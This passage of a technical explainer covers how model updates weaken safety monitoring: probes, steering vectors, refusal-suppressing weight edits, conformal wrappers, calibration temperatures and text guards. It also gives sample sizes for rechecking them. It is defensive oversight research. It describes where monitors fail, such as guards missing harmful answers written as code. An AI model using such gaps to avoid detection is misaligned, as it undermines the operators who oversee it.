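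After realigning a probe, an operator still has to reset its threshold. Shire and Kim tried two versions of realignment in 27 cases (the 18 tests above and nine of their own fine-tunes). One version allowed any matrix but penalised large entries, and the other allowed only rotations and reflections. Both preserved the ranking, but the first left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and the second did so in 13. One plausible reason is that a penalised fit tends to produce activations that vary less than the real ones. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, shrinking their spread by 10% cuts a 1% false-positive rate to about 0.5%.

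### Probes that can move between models

Another option is to build a probe that depends less on any one model's coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They run a few hundred anchor prompts through the model and join each prompt's activations from all layers into one long vector. For a new text with joined vector u and an anchor with joined vector v, the angle is

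arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, the probe's input for each text is a list of 300 angles, one between the text's activation and each anchor. Rotating every activation by the same amount leaves these angles unchanged. For example, the activation (1.5, 0.5) is 18.4 degrees from an anchor at (1, 0). After a quarter turn, they become (−0.5, 1.5) and (0, 1), which are still 18.4 degrees apart. To move the probe to another model, the operator only has to run the anchor prompts through that model, even if its activations are a different size.

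Bakker and Louizos tested whether probes can be moved between models, using probes that predicted whether a safety classifier would label a model's answer unsafe. On one set of prompts, an anchored probe had an AUROC of 0.949 on the model it came from and an average of 0.864 on other models. On a second set, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. Ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose activations are the same size.

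Anchoring doesn't always work. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the two transferred safety probes averaged 0.575 and 0.669, though the first figure is very uncertain because the model gave few unsafe answers. A transferred probe meant to predict whether the model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.524, close to chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the information was present in the model but represented differently than in the model the first probe came from.

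The more relevant test for an operator who updates one model used two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned to refuse unsafe requests. Anchored probes held up better than ordinary ones under both fine-tuning and quantisation. Fine-tuning can also change the angles, so the anchored probes' thresholds still need checking. In the tests between models, the share of cases caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than AUROC did.

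A company that hosts many customers' fine-tuned models could instead use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to generate a new detector for each model. Given measurements of how a fine-tuned model's activations respond to a small set of prompts, the hypernetwork produces a small safety classifier for that model in one step. The classifier runs beside the model and triggers a refusal when it detects a harmful prompt, so the model's weights don't change. The company has to train the hypernetwork beforehand, and a classifier generated from measurements instead of labelled examples still needs testing before use.

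### Steering vectors added at run time

Like a probe, a steering vector can fail after an update because the direction associated with a behaviour moves. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to teach three base models to refuse harmful requests: training them on example answers, on example answers with written reasoning, and on pairs of better and worse answers. In every model, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods.

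In the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions from the first and third kinds of training had a cosine similarity as low as 0.72. At that similarity, adding a vector of length 10 built for one version to the other's activations moves them by 7.2 along the other's refusal direction and by 6.9 at right angles to it. The movement at right angles does not contribute to refusal and may have side effects.

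The best layer and steering strength can change too. The refusal signal was strongest in layers 27 to 31 of the Gemma version trained on plain answers, and in layers 22 to 26 of the one trained on reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the three versions of Llama 3.1 8B at the same strength, scores on general-knowledge questions fell from 31.5% to 24.5% for the reasoning version and from 28.5% to 11.5% for the version trained on pairs. All three versions scored poorly even without steering.

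An old vector often keeps some of its effect on a closely related model. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related models. The table gives the gain from a borrowed vector as a percentage of the gain from the model's own:

| Model that received the vectors | From the base version | From the chat version | From the mathematics version |
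|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | – | 38% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 94% | – | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 36% | 21% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | – | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 55% | – | −34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 32% | 5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 28% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 74% | – | – |

Steering vectors moved from a base model to its chat version kept 55% to 94% of the gain. This transfer is the one most like an ordinary update. In one other case, the transferred vectors made the model perform worse than it did without them. The vectors targeted mathematics, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety vectors.

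Steering vectors transfer much worse between models that don't share a training history. In McCann's comparison of Pythia models, a vector transferred without a corrective rotation pushed the other model in the opposite direction. Activations in different model families often have different numbers of dimensions, so the operator can't add the old vector at all. It is usually simplest to save the pairs of contrasting prompts, run them through the new model to rebuild the vector, and choose the layer and strength again.

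### Edits stored in the weights

Operators who build a steering direction into the weights face a different problem. Later training could undo the edit, or restore the old behaviour in some other way. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this with five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They made one edit that suppressed refusals, chosen because refusals are easy to count, and another that made answers shorter. They then trained all the weights further, either on example answers or with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a second model's scores as rewards. The averages were:

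| | Original | Edited | Edited, then trained on examples | Edited, then trained with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answers to requests for brevity | 108 tokens | 61 tokens | 69 tokens | 59 tokens |

To measure how much of an edit's effect survived, they compared refusal rates:

share kept = (original rate − rate after training) / (original rate − edited rate)

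For the smallest Llama model, the edit cut refusals from 97% to 8%, and training on examples then raised them to 63%. The edit therefore kept (97 − 63)/(97 − 8), or 38%, of its effect. Across the five models, the refusal edits lost an average of 69% of their effect after training on examples and 2% after RLHF. The brevity edits lost 27% after training on examples, mostly because two of the five lost most of their effect.

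The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the comparison doesn't show that RLHF is gentler. What the data rewarded probably matters more than the kind of training. Glass and colleagues estimate that only about one in a thousand example answers was a refusal, yet this seems to have been enough to bring refusals back. Training the original models on the same examples raised their refusal rate only from 90% to 94%, so the large rise in the edited models came from recovering lost behaviour.

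Training reversed less than 1% of the edit in every run, even where refusals returned completely. It did change the weights along the edited direction, but the change was nearly orthogonal to the one that would have undone the edit. The models must have recovered in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Finding the edit still in the weights is therefore no evidence that it still works.

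The 69% figure does not apply directly to edits that make a model safer. The models behind that figure had learned to refuse before the edit suppressed refusal, and fine-tuning may restore an old behaviour more easily than it removes a newly strengthened one. Anyone who fine-tunes an edited model should still measure its behaviour again. Where the operator controls the software that runs the model, Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time instead of editing the model, and recomputing the vector after fine-tuning.

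### Recomputing a Laplace approximation

A Laplace approximation depends on the weights more directly than a probe does. It is a Gaussian centred at the trained weights θ̂, and its covariance H⁻¹ is the inverse of the loss curvature there. Its formula for predictions also uses J, the gradients of the logits at θ̂. An update changes θ̂, H and J, so the old formula has the wrong value for all three when applied to the new model.

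A model with one weight w shows the effect on the curvature. Suppose it gives the same probability of "yes", σ(w), to all 100 of its training examples, and the prior has a variance of 1. The curvature is then

H = 100 × σ(w)(1 − σ(w)) + 1

If 74 of the examples are labelled "yes", training settles at a weight of about 1.0. The curvature is 20.7, so the weight's standard deviation is 0.22. Suppose the developer then corrects some labels, so that 98 examples are labelled "yes", and retrains. The weight moves to about 2.95, the curvature falls to 5.7, and the standard deviation rises to 0.42. An operator who kept the old Gaussian would have the wrong mean and understate the standard deviation by almost half.

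How much work the new calculation takes depends on which weights the Gaussian covers. If it covers a LoRA adapter, training a new adapter makes the old Gaussian useless, because it describes weights that are no longer in the model. Fitting another takes little time compared with the fine-tuning itself. If the Gaussian covers only a yes-or-no classifier that reads the model's final activations, the curvature is

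H = Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) hₙhₙᵀ + λI

where hₙ is the activation for training example n and pₙ is the classifier's probability. Even if the classifier's own weights stay the same, an update to the model changes every hₙ. The operator has to run the training examples through the new model, retrain the classifier if necessary, and add up the sum again. For a classifier that reads a few thousand numbers, this is about as easy as retraining a probe.

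It is less clear whether a Laplace approximation still holds after quantisation. Rounding changes the weights slightly, so the old curvature may be nearly right, but the rounded weights are no longer exactly at a minimum of the loss. An operator who keeps the old Gaussian should at least check its confidence against labelled examples run through the quantised model.

A full recalculation needs the original training data. If an operator no longer has it, the old curvature matrix can stand in for the missing examples:

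H_new ≈ H_old + curvature from the new training examples

This is reasonable only after a small update, because H_old still measures the curvature at the old weights. In the one-weight example, the old value was already more than three times too large.

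## What a model update does to calibration, conformal thresholds and text classifiers

Temperature scaling, conformal wrappers and text guards need only a model's outputs, not its internal representations as a probe does, so an operator can usually run them unchanged on a new model. But the fitted temperature, the conformal threshold and the guard's measured error rates were all based on the old model's outputs. If the new model is more confident or writes differently, the software will still run, but these values will no longer fit.

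### Coverage after a change of settings

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, found that coverage can collapse even when the trained model and the questions stay the same. They tested eight open models with up to about seven billion parameters on four benchmarks with fixed answer options. Each model ran in 12 settings, which combined three numerical precisions (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) with four temperatures (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0). The researchers calibrated a wrapper for 90% coverage in each setting, then used it on a model running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The average coverage across the eight models was:

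| Benchmark | Calibrated in the same setting | Average of the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, an operator who expected 10 misses in 100 questions would have had 36 on average and 49 in the worst case. Calibrating on a mixture of all 12 settings gave only 68.6% coverage, because this ensures coverage only on average across the mixture.

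The proof of split conformal prediction ranks the new question's score among the calibration scores, so all the scores have to come from the same process. Each score depends on the model's probabilities, which change with a new precision or temperature. The calibration scores and the new score then have different distributions, so they can't be exchangeable, and the theorem no longer guarantees any minimum coverage. For example, if every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1, coverage is zero.

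Suppose three options have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2, their probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and a wrapper that keeps every option with a probability above 0.25 returns the first two. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the same wrapper returns only the first, so it now misses the right answer whenever that is the second option.

Raising the temperature can do even more damage. On DBPedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B was so accurate that its wrapper could reach 90% coverage with sets that averaged fewer than one answer. With the worst calibration setting for each temperature, its average coverage at 4-bit precision was 22%, and the sets averaged 0.22 answers, so most were empty. This is probably because the confidence threshold was very high, and few answers reached it once a higher temperature had flattened the probabilities.

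Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantisation can each cause such losses, but these averages don't separate the two effects. For any deployment setting, nine of the 11 other settings have a different temperature. An operator who can read the raw logits can avoid the temperature problem by computing every score at one fixed temperature, whatever the sampler uses. Choosing a different score helps less. With adaptive prediction sets on CommonsenseQA, worst-case coverage still ranged from 74% to 88% across the models.

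### Using the largest threshold

If the setting may change without the wrapper detecting it, an operator can calibrate separately in every possible setting and always use the largest threshold. A larger threshold can only add answers to a set, so each set contains every answer that the threshold for the actual setting would have included. Coverage is therefore at least 90% in every calibrated setting.

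The sets can become too large to be useful. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's results at 4-bit precision, averaged over the four temperatures, using the largest threshold increased the average MMLU-Pro set from 7.1 options to 8.9, out of about 9.5. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, the average rose from 2.0 to 3.8. Coverage was 97% to 98%, well above the target. Inferring the current setting from the model's probabilities usually produced even larger sets. If the software can record the setting with each answer, it can use the matching threshold. None of these methods covers a setting or model version that was missing from calibration.

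### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the wrapper correct itself after every question. It starts with the target miss rate α, then updates a working value αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. The wrapper uses αₜ in place of α to choose its threshold. With a 10% target and the researchers' step size of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

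The guarantee follows from adding up the updates:

αₜ₊₁ after T questions = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of misses)

The working value can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the wrapper returns every answer and can't miss, so the next step is upwards. Above 1, it returns nothing and must miss, so the next step is downwards. The total number of misses therefore has to stay close to αT:

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

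This holds however the questions or the model change. But at a step size of 0.005, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 1.8 points after 10,000, so the guarantee is weak in the short run.

The same calculation gives the number of extra misses that follow a model update. Suppose αₜ has to fall from 0.10 to 0.01 before coverage returns to 90%. With a step size of 0.005, this takes 0.09/0.005 = 18 more misses than the target allows. With a step size of 0.05, it takes only about two, but each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, so the size of the prediction sets fluctuates.

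Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of daily stock volatility. Its coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows, while a fixed target produced far too many misses for some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average over the stream. For example, a wrapper that returned every option for nine of every ten questions and no options for the tenth would satisfy a 90% guarantee.

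The method also needs to know after each question whether the set missed. A volatility forecaster finds out the next day, but the operator of an assistant often never learns the right answer. Several newer methods work with less feedback:

- *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers cases where the right answer becomes known only if the set contained it, as when a reviewer picks from a list.
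- *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) needs labels only for a random share of questions, which an operator could pay experts to provide.
- *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) lets a language model decline to answer and learns from partial feedback, though it notes that partial feedback often requires more examples.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) examines incorrect feedback. If users report only half of all misses and the wrapper counts the rest as hits, the updates balance out when the reported miss rate is 10%, which means the true rate is 20%.

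### How far the best temperature moves

In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) fitted temperatures for two seven-billion-parameter models that sorted sentences from medical abstracts into five categories. One was a general instruction-tuned version of Mistral. The other, BioMistral, was an earlier instruction-tuned version with further training on medical papers.

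| Model and prompt | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral, prompt A | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.44 |
| BioMistral, prompt B | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Mistral Instruct, prompt A | 4.64 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| Mistral Instruct, prompt B | 2.59 | 2.23 | 2.59 |

Quantisation hardly changed the fitted temperature. The search tried 64 temperatures, each about 16% higher than the last, and the values in each row of the table are at most one step apart. Changing the prompt moved Mistral Instruct's temperature by three or four steps, and changing the model under prompt A moved the temperature by six or seven. The exact values are uncertain because each fit used only 200 sentences and Mistral Instruct ran without its usual chat format.

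If a model gives 98% confidence on a yes-or-no question before correction, a temperature of 1.67 lowers it to 91%, and a temperature of 4.64 lowers it to 70%. An operator who replaced BioMistral with Mistral Instruct but kept the old temperature would show users 91% instead of 70%, which is far too high.

A change in the scoring software can have a similar effect. The category names are three to five tokens long, and a program can either add up their log-probabilities or average them. Switching from sums to averages raised the mean expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to about 0.29 for BioMistral and lowered it from 0.237 to about 0.10 for Mistral Instruct. Averaging divides each total by three to five, which is roughly equivalent to applying a temperature of that size. Such a temperature is about right for Mistral Instruct but too high for BioMistral. Rasmussen and Qin consider this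 explanation plausible but didn't test it.

They fitted no temperature for the base model. Chat training usually makes a model overconfident, so a temperature near 1 may suit a base model but not the assistant built from it. Mattei and Loureiro report that step-by-step reasoning also worsens calibration, so switching on a reasoning mode is enough reason to refit the temperature.

The best temperature can depend as much on the kind of question as on the model. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, the best temperature for one Llama model was 1.26 on one set of factual questions and 2.00 on another. An outdated temperature can also be worse than none. Jin and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 assistant whose ECE on multiple-choice questions was 0.178 without correction. A temperature fitted to a different kind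 of data raised it to 0.251, while one fitted to similar questions cut it to 0.022.

A new temperature may not be enough to correct for more severe quantisation. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) studied sampling temperatures rather than calibration. It found that a 3-bit version of Qwen3-4B sampled at 0.6 was, on average, as random as the full-precision model at about 0.74. For most tokens, quantisation kept the same first choice but spread the probabilities out, which a lower temperature would correct. For a few tokens, it changed the first choice and a higher temperature worked better, so no single temperature suits every token.

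### Running the same text guard on a new model

A text guard can score any model's text, but its measured error rates apply only to text like that in its test set. A guard that scores only prompts gives a prompt the same score whichever model answers it, so its false-positive rate stays the same as long as users keep sending similar prompts. A guard that scores responses receives the new model's text after an update, so both its false-positive and false-negative rates can change.

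Suppose a guard catches 95% of harmful answers written as prose and 60% of those written as code. If 10% of the old model's harmful answers are code, the guard catches 91.5% of them overall. If half of the new model's harmful answers are code, the same guard catches 77.5%. An operator can measure the difference by giving both models the same prompts and running the guard on both sets of responses at the same threshold.

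Bista and colleagues provide indirect evidence from moving their BERT classifier to a different collection of legitimate emails. It wrongly flagged about 17 of 801 emails there, compared with about 9 when they had calibrated it on the same collection. These counts are small, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

A new model may handle more languages than the old one, which encourages people to use it in languages the guard wasn't trained on. It may also write much longer reasoning, which gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If a guard has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm in every 1,000 tokens, it wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless responses of 1,000 tokens but about 2% of those with 20,000.

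Tool calls are harder to judge because the harm can depend on something outside the text. The same command to delete a folder may clear temporary files or destroy a customer's records, and a guard given only the command can't distinguish the two cases. An operator who gives a model new tools therefore has to test the guard on those tools and may need to include more context in the guard's input.

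When an update makes a model more capable, each miss becomes more serious even if the catch rate stays the same. A weak model's answer to a dangerous question may be too inaccurate to use, while a stronger model's answer may work. To keep the risk at its old level, an operator may therefore need a stricter threshold, which causes more false alarms.

Sometimes the guard is a general chat model, which its provider may also update. Chat models often give many inputs the same score, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with emails, so a new version that scores ordinary emails slightly higher could sharply increase false positives. Bista and colleagues recommend scoring new legitimate examples and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt.

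### Models that change behind a fixed name

A customer may not know that a hosted model has changed. The provider can point a general model name to a newer version, lower the numerical precision to save memory, or put a new classifier in front of the model. The customer's software still receives answers in the same format.

Requests sent to a single model name can also be answered by different models. For example, Fable 5's safeguards reroute flagged requests to a weaker model. A calibration temperature or threshold fitted to Fable 5 doesn't apply to the weaker model's answers, so the software should record which model produced each answer.

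Version pinning means requesting one specific release instead of a general name, which gives the operator time to test a new release before switching. Saeed and colleagues accept an update to their own models only if it does significantly better on held-out questions of a new kind and loses no more than five percentage points of accuracy on earlier kinds. They then set a separate threshold for the new kind, whether or not they accept the update.

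Researchers sometimes don't record which model versions they used. Rasmussen and Qin used the default versions available in August 2026 without recording exact identifiers, which they acknowledge makes their results harder to reproduce. An operator can keep the original files of an open-weight model. If the model is hosted, its precision or the classifiers around it may change even when the operator pins the version, and the provider may eventually retire that version.

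An operator can look for unannounced changes by sending the same stored prompts every day and comparing the log-probabilities or text with earlier results. If a change affects 5% of a given kind of prompt, a random sample of 59 such prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt. Outputs can vary slightly even without an update, so the operator first has to measure the normal variation.

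Live traffic can provide another warning without labels. Saeed and colleagues compared how often a model chose each option in its last 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. Detectors based on confidence or on the model's internal representation of the input missed changes in the mix of right answers, and this test detected 95% to 99% of those changes. They designed the test for changes in traffic, but a model update that favoured different options could also set it off. Distinguishing the two causes requires a check such as stored prompts, which never change.

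Saeed and colleagues cite a finding that repeated fine-tuning can ruin a wrapper's coverage before it reduces accuracy, so the operator has to measure coverage directly rather than rely on accuracy.

### How many examples a recheck needs

Some old labels remain valid after an update. A multiple-choice question has the same right answer whichever model answers it, so an operator can rerun stored questions on the new model to refit a temperature or conformal threshold. Labels on prompts usually remain valid too. But someone has to label the new model's responses before they can be used to test a response guard.

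Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that a guard's false-positive rate is at most 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of no false alarms in n independent harmless examples would be 0.99ⁿ. This has to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The operator therefore needs 299 harmless examples with no false alarms. But a guard with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass this test only 22% of the time. A larger sample allows for a few false alarms and gives a good guard a better chance:

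| Harmless examples | Most false alarms allowed | Chance that a guard with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 5,000 | 38 | 99% |

The examples have to resemble current traffic, and an operator who has just reset the threshold needs a separate sample for this test. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples to set the threshold. When they targeted a 1% false-positive rate, their BERT classifier averaged 0.6% with either 100 or 1,000 calibration emails, but the standard deviation across samples fell from 0.6 points with 100 emails to 0.2 points with 1,000. All the samples came from the same 2,000 emails, so the true variation with 1,000 is probably larger.

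A large fall in coverage is much easier to detect. An operator with a 90% target could check 50 labelled questions and raise an alarm at 10 or more misses. The alarm would sound about 2.5% of the time if coverage were still 90%, and more than 99% of the time if it had fallen to 64%, as it did on average for MMLU-Pro. The operator would need about 1,500 labelled questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88%.

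Calibration error is noisy in small samples. Rasmussen and Qin measured an ECE of 0.151 on 200 sentences and 0.117 on 2,000 for the same version of BioMistral. A similar difference after an update would be weak evidence that calibration had changed.

Measuring a guard's catch rate requires harmful examples, which are usually the hardest to collect. If the rate is about 90%, estimating it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 860 harmful examples, and the estimate applies only to attacks like those in the sample.
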